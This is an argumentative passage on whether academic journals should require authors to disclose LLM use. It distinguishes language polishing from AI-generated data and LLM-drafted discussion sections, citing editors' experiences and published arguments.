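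The case against requiring disclosure is strong for routine editing. A statement that an LLM polished the prose doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a trial, and editors can rarely verify it. It may also prejudice reviewers. One participant in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment warned that forced disclosure of behind-the-scenes help could bring bias for or against LLMs into editorial decisions. ACM has accepted much of this argument by dropping its disclosure requirement for writing.

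Minge Xie's view that journals should judge scholarship on its merits has some support from his own experience as an editor. Yan and colleagues report that he received a paper whose authors disclosed that AI had generated the study design and simulation. The work looked complete but lacked depth. He could see this by reading the paper, and the disclosure did not improve the research. Xie did not want to abolish disclosure, because he thought journals should judge merit on the condition that authors are transparent and the intellectual work is their own.

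The main reply is that readers can't judge all of a paper's merits from the text alone. A table of diagnoses looks the same whether two doctors read the records or an LLM inferred the diagnoses from billing codes, and readers need to know which method was used before they can judge the result. Leung (2026) makes this case for JMIR in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*. She wants authors to describe AI that generated, processed or analyzed data in the Methods, as they would any other instrument. She adds that if authors say what the tool did and who verified the results, reviewers can spend their limited time on the parts that need it.

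This reply is convincing for research use, but it doesn't justify asking about minor language edits. Many sceptics would accept disclosing research use but not polishing, since their objection is to disclosing help with writing, and the draft global standard also exempts polishing. The harder disagreement is over text that an LLM drafted. Sceptics can argue that reviewers should catch exaggerated conclusions whoever wrote them, but a reviewer who knows that an LLM drafted the discussion has a specific reason to check each of its claims against the results. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which LLMs tended to exaggerate and overgeneralize when they summarized scientific papers.
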